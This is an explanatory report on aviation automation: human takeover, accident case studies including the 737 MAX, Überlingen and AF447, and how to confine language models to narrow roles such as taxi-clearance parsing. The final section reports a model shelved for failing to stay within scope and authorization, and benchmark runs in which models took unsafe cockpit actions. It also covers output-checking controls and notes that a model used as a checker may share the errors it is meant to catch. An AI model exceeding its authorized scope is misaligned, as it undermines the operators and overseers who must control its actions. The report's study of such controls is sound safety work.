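Surveys like EASA's can measure whether people would accept a system, but not how often they would check it. Slides from a 2021 meeting at the National Academies distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is a behavior. People may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, even if they trust the automation, and may use automation they distrust because they are busy or their employer requires it.

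### Skills that fade

A supervisor who notices a failure must still be able to do the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios while the researchers varied the automation, introduced faults and recorded significant deviations from speed, altitude or course. In the most demanding condition, the pilots flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows them how to steer.

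According to Werfelman, pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with cognitive skills such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills, like riding a bicycle, tend to last, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

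*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand flying. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand using only basic instrument readings, and the results pointed to erosion of fine-motor flying skills. This does not necessarily contradict Casner's findings, because a pilot may hold the approach path less precisely than before without making the significant deviations that Casner and his colleagues counted. The 2016 study's larger sample is also more likely to reveal small differences.

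When a pilot has to take over, the loss of cognitive skills is probably more serious than the loss of manual ones. A pilot who steers slightly roughly can still land, but one who does not know where the aircraft is may fly towards a mountain, however accurately they steer. A few minutes of manual flying each month would give pilots practice at steering, but it would do little for navigation and diagnosis unless they also had to work out the route or find a fault. An airline that wants pilots to take over from a navigation system has to make them practise navigating without it.

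### Explanations, alerts and training

Designers can try to keep people in the loop by showing them what the automation is doing, which researchers call *transparency*. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but its third experiment did not repeat the result for automation that carried out procedures. Showing that a pump has started is easier than explaining why a program has chosen one procedure and what it will do four steps later, and people have less time to absorb the explanation.

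The 2014 meta-analysis also did not find an effect of clearer displays on performance after failures, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. Explanations may help, but a developer should not claim that a good explanation makes takeover safe without testing takeovers in which people are given that explanation.

Alerts could shorten a different part of the delay. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the display still showed the automation as active when it missed a conflict, and the students heard an alarm only if the aircraft lost separation. An earlier alert would presumably have helped them notice the problem sooner, but it would not have told them how to solve it. Like remote oversight, such an alert depends on the system detecting its own failure.

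Training can include automation failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that experiencing such failures in training affected how people later worked with an automated aid. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so a well-prepared crew may have less difficulty than the results suggest. But the results may also understate the difficulty, because participants waiting for something to fail in a simulator are probably more alert than pilots nine hours into an uneventful flight.

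### Assistants in HAIKU

The EU-funded HAIKU project is designing AI assistants for aviation, several of which would help people when taking over is hardest. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) describes one for a pilot flying alone. A sudden event may startle the pilot, who may then look at the wrong instruments. The assistant directs the pilot's attention to the ones needed to resolve the emergency. It is Level 1B in EASA's scheme, so the pilot stays in charge.

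Another assistant helps a crew choose a new airport when bad weather or a closure stops them landing as planned. It takes into account the type of aircraft, the runway length, the remaining fuel and passengers' connections. The crew and the system negotiate a solution, so the assistant is classed as Level 2B. A third system would manage drones and air taxis over a city at Level 3A.

The startle assistant could make it easier for pilots to take over from other automation, but it is also another machine that may be wrong. A startled pilot will find it hard to question whether the highlighted instrument is the right one. A useful experiment would compare pilots with no assistant, a correct assistant and one that highlights the wrong instrument. If an assistant saved five seconds when correct but delayed recovery by a minute when wrong, it would have to be correct more than 12 times for each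 error to save time on average.

The same project's tower assistant, which suggests the order in which aircraft use a runway, is further along. Kirwan and colleagues report that some users did not understand what its different levels of explanation were for. According to their analysis, if the connection between the assistant and the controller's screen broke, the controller would see an old sequence that still looked valid, so the screen has to show whether the connection is working. Unannounced flights, such as those from a flying school, would not appear in the sequence until the controller added them by hand.

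These are valuable findings about design, but Kirwan and colleagues do not report how quickly or accurately controllers recovered when the assistant was wrong. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues is recent, but it tested students using ordinary automation. The case that AI assistants help people take over therefore still depends largely on evidence from older kinds of automation.

### Flying with fewer pilots

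EASA has studied a case in which takeover would be especially difficult. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly an airliner during cruise while the other rested. In *single-pilot operations*, only one pilot would be aboard. EASA had a research consortium assess the risks, including incapacitation of the pilot at the controls, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of a colleague who could catch mistakes.

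The consortium concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that flying with one pilot during cruise would be as safe as flying with two. EASA then turned to how more advanced cockpits might improve safety with the present crew. Better technology might still make up the difference, but the conclusion suggests that a resting pilot is a weak fallback, because they would have to wake up, return to the controls and understand the situation before they could help.

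### When a person is an adequate fallback

Automation can be safer than manual control even when crews are slow or unreliable at taking over. Suppose that crews doing a task by hand cause an accident on one flight in a million, and that a machine doing the same task fails dangerously on one flight in 100,000. If crews recover from 95% of the failures, the accident rate halves to one in two million. If they recover from only 80%, it doubles to one in 500,000. At 90%, automation and manual control are equally safe. If the machine fails only once in ten million flights, automation is safer even if crews never recover.

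Evidence about takeover therefore matters most for moderately reliable machines. Many narrow AI systems may be in this range, at least at first, because EASA currently keeps learned components out of the functions that demand the highest assurance. A developer who relies on the crew should measure the whole response, from noticing the failure and understanding the situation to choosing an action and carrying it out. If a slow but competent pilot needs 20 seconds for this, the system's remit should exclude conditions in which a failure becomes irreversible in 15. The experiments support using systems that inform people and leave the choice to them, but the false alarms in the study by Griffiths and colleagues show that people also choose badly.

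A remote supervisor of a whole flight has a harder job. The supervisor has made few of the recent decisions, cannot feel the aircraft move, and may be watching several other aircraft. Suppose each drone needs an average of two minutes of a supervisor's attention every ten hours, at random times. With six drones, the chance that another will need help while the supervisor is dealing with one is about 1.7%. With 20, it is about 6.3%. But a storm could affect all the drones at once, so these figures are far too optimistic for the emergencies that matter most. Remote supervision is therefore much easier to defend for small drones that can make themselves safe than for airliners.

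Moving tasks between people and machines as workload changes could, in principle, keep people involved without overloading them. Griffiths and colleagues looked for signs that could trigger these transfers. Every three minutes, students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally resolve 80% of such conflicts would then resolve about 70%. Higher fatigue also reduced the odds, while higher trust improved them.

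These signs are not yet dependable. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload and found that increased trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that more automation could help people cope with heavier demands, and that less could help people who are at risk of responding poorly to a failure. These suggestions conflict when applied to a controller with too much traffic, who may be in both groups. More automation would relieve the controller now but probably slow the takeover if the machine then failed, while less would add to the load that was causing the mistakes.

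## Do declared limits hold in service?

In experiments on takeover, researchers stage the failures, but airlines, air forces and private owners have flown with automation for decades, and investigators have documented some of its failures in detail. Five cases show how limits on automation have worked in practice: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the collision over Überlingen, the loss of Air France Flight 447, automatic ground avoidance on the F-16, and Garmin's emergency landing system.

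None of the five systems used machine learning, so the cases provide no evidence about how well a neural network copes with unfamiliar inputs or how often a learned component fails. But a cap on authority, or a rule about when a system switches off, raises many of the same problems whatever software the system uses. The table describes each system's remit by function, authority, conditions and duration.

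| System | Functions | Authority | Conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS on the 737 MAX, at the time of the accidents | Push the nose down | Moves the stabiliser without approval; pilots can trim against it or cut power to the trim motors | Nose apparently too high, flaps up, autopilot off | Seconds at a time, with repeats |
| TCAS | Detect nearby aircraft and advise a climb or descent | Advice only | Another aircraft with a working transponder on a possible collision course | Until the aircraft are clear of each other |
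| Autopilot and automatic thrust on the A330 | Hold the selected path and speed | Move the controls to meet targets the crew select | Valid flight data, including airspeed | Up to hours |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Steer away from the ground | Takes the controls; the pilot can override it | Predicted impact, with almost no time left to avoid it | Seconds |
| Garmin Autoland | Choose an airport, fly there, make radio calls, land and stop | Full control until someone cancels it | A button press, or signs that the pilot cannot fly | The rest of the flight |

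### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

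Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could act only if the angle of attack was high and the aircraft was under a high load from turning or pulling up. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. The engineers removed the load condition, which a slow aircraft would not meet, and let MCAS move the stabiliser several times as far, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. The function of MCAS was still to lower the nose, but it could now act in many more conditions.

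The change also removed a safeguard. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so without the load condition a single faulty sensor could activate it in ordinary flight.

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. It also assumed that they would cancel each repeated activation in turn, so it treated several activations as no worse than one. The "major" classification made dependence on one sensor easier to accept, because designers must protect against single faults most strictly where the result could be catastrophic.

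But small errors in cancelling MCAS activations could add up. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by one unit and the crew reverse 80% of that before the next. After ten such cycles, the stabiliser is two units out of position, although MCAS has never moved it more than one unit at a time. A cap on each action has little value if the system can keep repeating the action, as in the earlier example of successive 200-foot descents.

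A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed near Addis Ababa the following March, killing all 157, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. In both accidents, MCAS responded to false angle-of-attack readings. When the pilots used the electric trim to raise the nose, MCAS paused for a few seconds and then pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the trim motors but could not then move the stabiliser by hand, apparently because of the aerodynamic force on it at that speed.

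After an 18-month investigation, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", a lack of transparency by managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Business Jet Traveler lists assumptions about pilots' response times among the report's criticisms, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) notes that these pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS. Boeing had left the system out of their manuals, even though they were the safeguard against it.

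Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. Before it returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and never with more force than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. These changes limit when MCAS can act, for how long and with how much total authority, but they don't change its function. Pilots also had to practise for MCAS failures in a simulator.

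Limiting MCAS to one function gave very little protection. Its history strengthens the arguments for narrow authority and for stating conditions precisely. Both arguments would also apply if a learned component had estimated the angle of attack. A designer who widened that component's conditions late in development would have to reconsider every assumption that relied on the old ones.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

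Unlike MCAS, which took the controls, the collision-avoidance system TCAS only advises pilots. On the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Their collision killed 71 people and destroyed both aircraft, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

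The controller noticed the conflict late. According to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, he gave the instruction meant to avoid a collision only 43 seconds before impact. The sequence was then as follows:

| Time before impact | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | Controller tells the crew to descend | No instruction |
| A few seconds later | TCAS advises a climb; the crew descend | TCAS advises a descent; the crew descend |
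| 22 seconds | Still descending | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 seconds | Still descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 seconds | TCAS advises a faster climb | Still descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories could have kept the aircraft apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below it by following the controller's instruction. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. But TCAS did not take account of the controller's instruction, and the controller could not see the TCAS advisories. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

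On the cockpit recording, one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system was advising a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had less than 40 seconds, at night, to decide which to obey.

The existing rules did not settle the question. According to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the systemic causes that the BFU identified included international and national rules on TCAS, and instructions from its manufacturer and airlines, that "were not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The investigators concluded that the design of TCAS allowed only one procedure, to follow the advisory at once and then tell the controller. Pausing to check with the controller could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft.

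Unclear priority was only one cause. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU gave the immediate causes as the controller noticing the conflict late and the Tupolev crew deciding to keep descending against the TCAS advisory. The air navigation company had also for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. A second controller might have spotted the conflict early enough to avoid a TCAS advisory.

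Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts a controller, a rule that could have prevented the Überlingen collision. A matching FAA order bars controllers in the United States from contradicting an advisory once a crew has reported following it. That order would not have prevented the collision, because the controller told the Tupolev to descend before TCAS had issued any advisory to climb or descend. The Boeing's crew also reported following its advisory only 13 seconds before impact.

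A clear rule still depends on people following it. On a pilots' forum, Squawk7777 (2013) reposted a summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision in June 2011, when a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. Later versions of TCAS give some protection against this mistake because they are better at detecting an aircraft that is not following its advisory and reversing the advice to the other one.

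### Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals obstructed its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer matched. The flight control system rejected the data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control law with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The system responded "as designed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

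The design was reasonable in one respect, because an autopilot using a falsely high airspeed reading might have slowed the aircraft until it stalled. The designers required valid airspeed data for the automation to operate, and it stopped when it no longer had that data.

The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. His two co-pilots had to fly by hand in thin air, where the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is narrow, and work out which instruments to trust. They also had less protection from their own mistakes than they were used to. The appropriate response was the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives crews known combinations of nose angle and thrust that keep the aircraft flying safely while they diagnose the fault.

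According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot called for that procedure, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Within a minute of the disconnection, the pilots' inputs had taken it outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. It hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the trouble began, killing all 228 people aboard.

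The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, attributed the accident to a succession of events. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that these began with a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds" and included control inputs that destabilised the flight path. Because the inconsistency was temporary, the crew would have needed to hold a steady attitude only until the readings recovered.

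The ice took away the crew's speed readings, the autopilot and some of the protections at the same moment. The crew were meant to take over when the automation failed, but they had lost the same speed information. Designers could have made the handover less abrupt. The aircraft could still measure its nose angle, so a simpler mode might have held that angle and the existing thrust for a minute while the crew diagnosed the fault. Such a mode would need its own limits, since holding the last angle and thrust would be wrong if the aircraft were already climbing steeply.

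The BEA made 25 safety recommendations, according to The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*. Airlines replaced the type of probe involved, and regulators expanded training in manual flying and stall recovery. These changes left the airspeed condition in place, but they made the aircraft less likely to lose its speed data and crews better prepared for that loss.

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

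Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or focus so closely on a target that they do not notice the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares a possible recovery with stored terrain data. If the recovery would leave too little clearance, the system takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

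The system waits until almost the last moment because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second needs roughly 1,500 feet to level off with a 5 g pull-up, and loses another 580 feet for every second before the pull-up starts. If the system intervened two seconds before it had to, it would interrupt any dive in which the pilot planned a similar pull-up that cleared the ground by less than 1,160 feet. If it intervened a fifth of a second early, that figure would fall to 116 feet.

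*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the designers gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than saving the aircraft. Pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting their attacks, and it could then no longer protect them. An unwanted pull-up near other aircraft could also cause an accident. A former F-16 pilot writing for SOFREP recalls that an older version, which only gave warnings, produced nuisance alarms and often warned very late.

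Auto GCAS therefore has great authority, but only in extremely narrow conditions. By the time it acts, a pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already, so the two seldom conflict. Pilots can also override it, as Defence Blog notes.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while *Auto GCAS*, from its developer Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The totals probably date from different times. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of controlled flights into terrain. Combined with the laboratory's 75% figure, this would mean preventing about 74% of F-16 fatalities, but that is a developer's estimate of what the system could do, not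 a measured reduction.

Individual saves can be quite convincing. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. In the first case, Auto GCAS engaged at about 2,600 feet. An unconscious pilot in a dive is unlikely to recover unaided, and because the system acts so late, investigators do not have to guess much about what would have happened without it.

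The record is much weaker on nuisance activations. Test crews told Edwards Air Force Base that engineers had adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010 to widen protection and reduce potential nuisances. But there does not appear to be a public count of how often the system has taken the controls unnecessarily in service, so the designers' first priority is the hardest for outsiders to check.

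### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, whereas Garmin Autoland may fly the aircraft for the rest of the journey. Garmin designed it for when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself after a long period without pilot input, after unstable flight, or when the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport within 200 nautical miles, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. Anyone at the controls can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

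So Autoland performs many functions, like the whole-flight systems that developers want for cargo, but it operates only when there may otherwise be nobody flying the aircraft. It therefore only has to be better than a passenger with no training, whereas a landing system used on every flight would have to be at least as good as a healthy pilot.

Some of Autoland's limitations are acceptable in an emergency but would be intolerable in routine service. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) warns that the system cannot detect other aircraft, will not abandon a landing if something blocks the runway, and may land on a runway that other traffic is not using. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that it will not change its route when a controller asks. The system relies on other people to clear its path, so it broadcasts an emergency message and normally flies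 straight and level for 25 seconds before turning. Two aircraft flying head-on at 300 knots each would get about 4.2 nautical miles closer in that time.

Autoland's first complete use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, reports that a twin-engine King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically, and Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

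Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud among mountains, with ice forming and no explanation for the pressure loss. It also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots could monitor the flight and switch Autoland off, but they could not let it fly while replacing its radio announcements with their own. That division of tasks made sense for an unconscious pilot but was awkward for this crew.

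Autoland nevertheless announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. It had detected low cabin pressure but could not directly tell whether the pilots were conscious. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. Sweeney and Ali (2025) originally reported in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* that the pilot was incapacitated, and their outlet later corrected the story. The false message did no obvious harm, since controllers would have given the aircraft priority anyway. It could do more harm if a controller withheld questions or warnings that a conscious crew could have acted on.

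The FAA said in December that it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board was gathering information to decide whether to investigate too. As of October 2026, neither appears to have published a finding. Most of what is known about the flight therefore comes from the operator and manufacturer, although recordings of the radio calls and the flight track support their account of the landing.

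*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation. Autoland has also activated briefly on at least one other flight. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes a Cirrus jet that was struck by an unidentified object on approach to Austin, Texas, in September 2024. Early data suggested that Autoland activated twice, for 10 seconds each time. The pilot landed the aircraft.

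A single success is weak statistical evidence of reliability. A system that worked only 5% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first use, so the King Air landing alone can't rule out with more than 95% confidence that Autoland is that unreliable. Garmin's flight tests provide far more evidence that Autoland can land. The emergency showed that it also worked in bad weather with a real pressure failure, but did not test whether passengers would cope with an incapacitated pilot.

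Autoland also has an unresolved problem with TCAS. The British authority says an aircraft under Autoland's control will not respond to a TCAS advisory, so TCAS may have to reverse its advice to the other crew. The FAA also says the two systems are not linked. IFATCA says in its paper that the aircraft can comply with these advisories, but it relies on secondary accounts of the system. The regulators' description is safer to plan around. If a controller has not moved other traffic in time, the other crew may have to avoid a collision alone.

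Software updates have changed some limits. In its overview, the FAA says Autoland does not check notices about closed runways. According to the newer British notice, recent versions can read digital notices and avoid airports that have clearly closed, but not every aircraft has them. A controller hearing the automated call cannot tell which version the aircraft has. The FAA alerted controllers to Autoland in *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), but six years later IFATCA wrote that air traffic services were still not well informed about such systems and that no standard international message existed for announcing them.

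### Why narrowing does not prevent every failure

The three sets of accidents involved different kinds of failure. In the MCAS accidents, the limit itself was inadequate, because capping each activation did not contain the total harm. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected at its limit, as designed, but the pilots could not control the aircraft after taking over. At Überlingen, air traffic control and TCAS gave conflicting instructions, either of which could have worked alone.

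These categories overlap. The MCAS accidents also involved a poor handover to pilots, and the Überlingen collision began with a controller who noticed the conflict late. But the categories need different remedies, and a narrower remit mainly helps with the first. Restricting MCAS further would have helped, and Boeing eventually did so. Restricting the A330's autopilot to a smaller range of conditions would have made it disconnect more often. TCAS already had one function and no authority over the controls, so its remit could hardly have been narrower.

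Narrowing each system's remit can even make the other two kinds more likely, because dividing a flight among separate systems adds handovers and possible conflicts. It may also leave nobody responsible for making the systems work together, just as nobody controlled both TCAS and the Zurich control room.

A priority rule can resolve some of these conflicts in advance. It must cover people as well as machines and not depend on information that one side will lack. "Follow TCAS" meets that requirement because a pilot can obey it without knowing what the controller can see. A rule that Autoland must follow TCAS would need a connection between the two and, as with PYCASX, a decision about priority near terrain.

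### What five cases leave out

The three sets of accidents killed 645 people, while Auto GCAS has saved about a dozen pilots. The difference between these numbers doesn't show whether automation is safe, because accident files leave out the flights that ended safely, as Holbrook and colleagues pointed out, and developers publicise saves because they are good for the product. TCAS has presumably prevented many collisions since its introduction, but nobody can list them with the precision of an accident report.

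The same bias affects conclusions about individual failures. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same MCAS fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the trim motors and completed their flight. During the Air France investigation, the BEA studied other cases in which A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise without crashing. Someone who read only about the fatal flights would overestimate how often crews fail at such takeovers. Counting only the recoveries would also mislead, because it would hide how little margin those crews had.

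Counts of saves are also biased, because they depend on who judges what would have happened without the system. A save is clear when the pilot was unconscious but uncertain when the pilot was already reaching for the controls, and a developer has a reason to count both. Unnecessary activations need the same scrutiny, since a system with one save and 50 dangerous interruptions would look excellent if only saves were counted.

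For an AI-based system, a regulator could collect the missing figures from the first day of service. The operator would record every activation, automatic disconnection and override, along with the hours flown and what the crew did next, whether or not anything went wrong. If a runtime monitor disconnected a learned system 1,000 times and crews struggled after 30 of them, the regulator would have evidence of a problem in 3% of disconnections long before it caused an accident.

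## Can a general-purpose model be given a narrow role?

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text that can attempt almost any task described in words. The networks in ACAS Xu could only score collision advisories, which helped keep them within their remit. A language model that interprets taxi clearances could also write a weather briefing or recommend shutting down an engine. Its remit can still be narrow, but its designers have to enforce the limits. They can instruct the model, restrict its inputs, outputs and tools, or check each output independently.

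### Limits set by instruction

The easiest way to limit a general-purpose model is with a prompt, a text that gives the model its role and rules. A prompt changes how likely each output is, but it does not make any output impossible. A model that followed its instructions 99.9% of the time would still break them about once a day at an airport that issued 1,000 taxi clearances daily.

Adding rules to a model's prompt can make it worse at its job. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller during a 36-turn radio exchange from a real flight around San Francisco Bay. They wrote five prompts, the lightest of which did little more than assign the role. For the strictest ones, a pilot identified mistakes in the models' earlier replies, and the researchers turned these into prohibitions and examples. They measured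 how closely each reply matched the real controller's words, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt also included a transcript of another flight, replies scored about 0.24 with the three lightest prompts and 0.16 with the strictest.

Under the strictest prompt, the models often replied "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance. Each "Roger" became part of the conversation and made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the score for this prompt rose to 0.22.

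That experiment measured the quality of the replies, so it is weak evidence of how often a model leaves its assigned role. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are more direct evidence. The company shelved the model in September 2026 because the tests found that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

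### Limits on inputs, outputs and tools

Designers can also put conventional software between the model and everything else. The software passes only certain inputs to the model, accepts only outputs from a fixed list, and limits which tools the model can use. A model with no connection to the brakes cannot release them, regardless of its prompt. Engineers can verify these limits without understanding the model, but the limits do not ensure that the model chooses correctly among the permitted outputs.

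*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit. The models acted as the pilot who monitors the aircraft and operates its systems while a colleague flies. They could read instruments and set switches, but to restart an engine they had to carry out the necessary steps and could not simply declare it running. The software rejected invalid commands but carried out valid ones that were unsafe, so that the researchers could count them.

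The most successful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke a safety rule in about six of its 219 runs. Across all the models, 296 of 2,628 runs (11%) included a violation. In one scenario, a model might break a rule by restoring electrical power before a fire was out. The model had permission to use every switch involved.

### An independent check

Another program can check each of the model's outputs before anyone acts on it. This guarantees only the properties that the program can test. If it can verify that a proposed taxi route follows connected taxiways, no disconnected route will get through, however badly the model performs. But it may not be able to verify that the controller approved the route.

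A second language model could compare the route with the controller's words, but it may share the first model's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues examined failed runs by four models. In four kinds of emergency, at least three of the models gave the same sort of wrong reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook, so a similar model checking their decisions might well have approved the error.

Ghazanfari and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the other models' radio calls. Its overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with a human expert's on 180 calls, which makes it useful for comparing models but too unreliable to approve individual clearances. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings while scoring, so the correlation probably overstates their agreement.

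### Turning a taxi clearance into a route

Suppose a controller tells an airliner to taxi to runway 27 via taxiways Bravo and Delta, and to hold short of taxiway Echo until another aircraft has passed. A speech recogniser converts the instruction to text, and a language model converts the text into a route on the cockpit map. The model may produce only the fields below, which are based on the details that *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) treats as critical in instructions to taxi or hold.

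| Field | Permitted output | Check by conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Taxi, hold or unclear | Reject anything else |
| Callsign | One callsign | Must match this aircraft |
| Taxiways | Up to five names from the airport map, in order | Must connect to one another and to the aircraft's position |
| Stopping point | A holding point or junction on the map | Must lie on the route |
| Runway | A runway at this airport | Must match the runway in the flight computer |

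The model has no field in which to enter permission to cross a runway. The software marks a stop before every runway on the route, and only the crew can remove it. The model therefore cannot cause a runway crossing by making up a permission or missing an instruction to stop.

The system would work as follows:

1. The pilots listen to the clearance and read it back to the controller, as they do now.
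2. The recogniser and the model fill in the fields.
3. The software compares the result with the map, the aircraft's position and the flight computer.
4. If the result passes, the display shows the proposed route. The pilots compare it with the clearance they read back, then accept or reject it.
5. If a check fails, the model returns "unclear" or five seconds pass without an answer, the display shows no route. The pilots use their notes and the airport chart, and ask the controller to repeat anything they are unsure of.

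The fallback is safe because it is what crews already do, and the aircraft can wait at the gate while they do it. The route appears only after the readback because pilots who saw it earlier might read the model's mistake to the controller instead of what they had heard. The controller might catch the mistake, but the crew would have lost an independent check.

The map check can reject most incorrect routes, but not all of them. At an airport with 20 taxiways, there are 1,984,000 possible sequences of one to five different taxiways. If the gate determines the first taxiway, and each taxiway leads to three others, at most 121 of those sequences are physically possible (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81), and the software can reject the rest. Up to 120 incorrect routes could still pass the connection test, though fewer would also lead to runway 27.

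The map also cannot show that the model left out the instruction to hold short of Echo, because the route is valid with or without the stop. Only someone who heard the clearance, or another program that interpreted the audio, could catch the omission. Chang and colleagues surveyed five licensed controllers, who rated conditions attached to an instruction almost as critical as the callsign.

Later clearances often amend earlier ones. The software could give the model the route the crew last accepted, instead of the model's own previous answer. This would prevent the compounding errors that Ghazanfari and colleagues observed. They also found that models that had been shown a real controller's messages were more likely to invent details such as wind and pressure settings. The taxi system has no field for such details, so they could not reach the display.

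### If the model could issue the command

As long as the crew confirm each route, the system would be Level 1B in EASA's scheme. If the model could send routes directly to an automatic taxi system, the system would be at least Level 2A, even with the same list of permitted outputs.

Suppose that in one of every 200 clearances the model produces an incorrect route that passes the map check, and that crews catch 95% of these errors before accepting the route. An airport with 1,000 clearances a day would have one uncaught error every four days. If the model issued the command itself, five aircraft a day would start to follow an incorrect route. The pilots might notice some of these errors early, but an aircraft moving at 10 metres a second travels 50 metres in the five seconds they might take to react. When two airliners meet nose to nose on a narrow taxiway, one usually needs a tug to get out.

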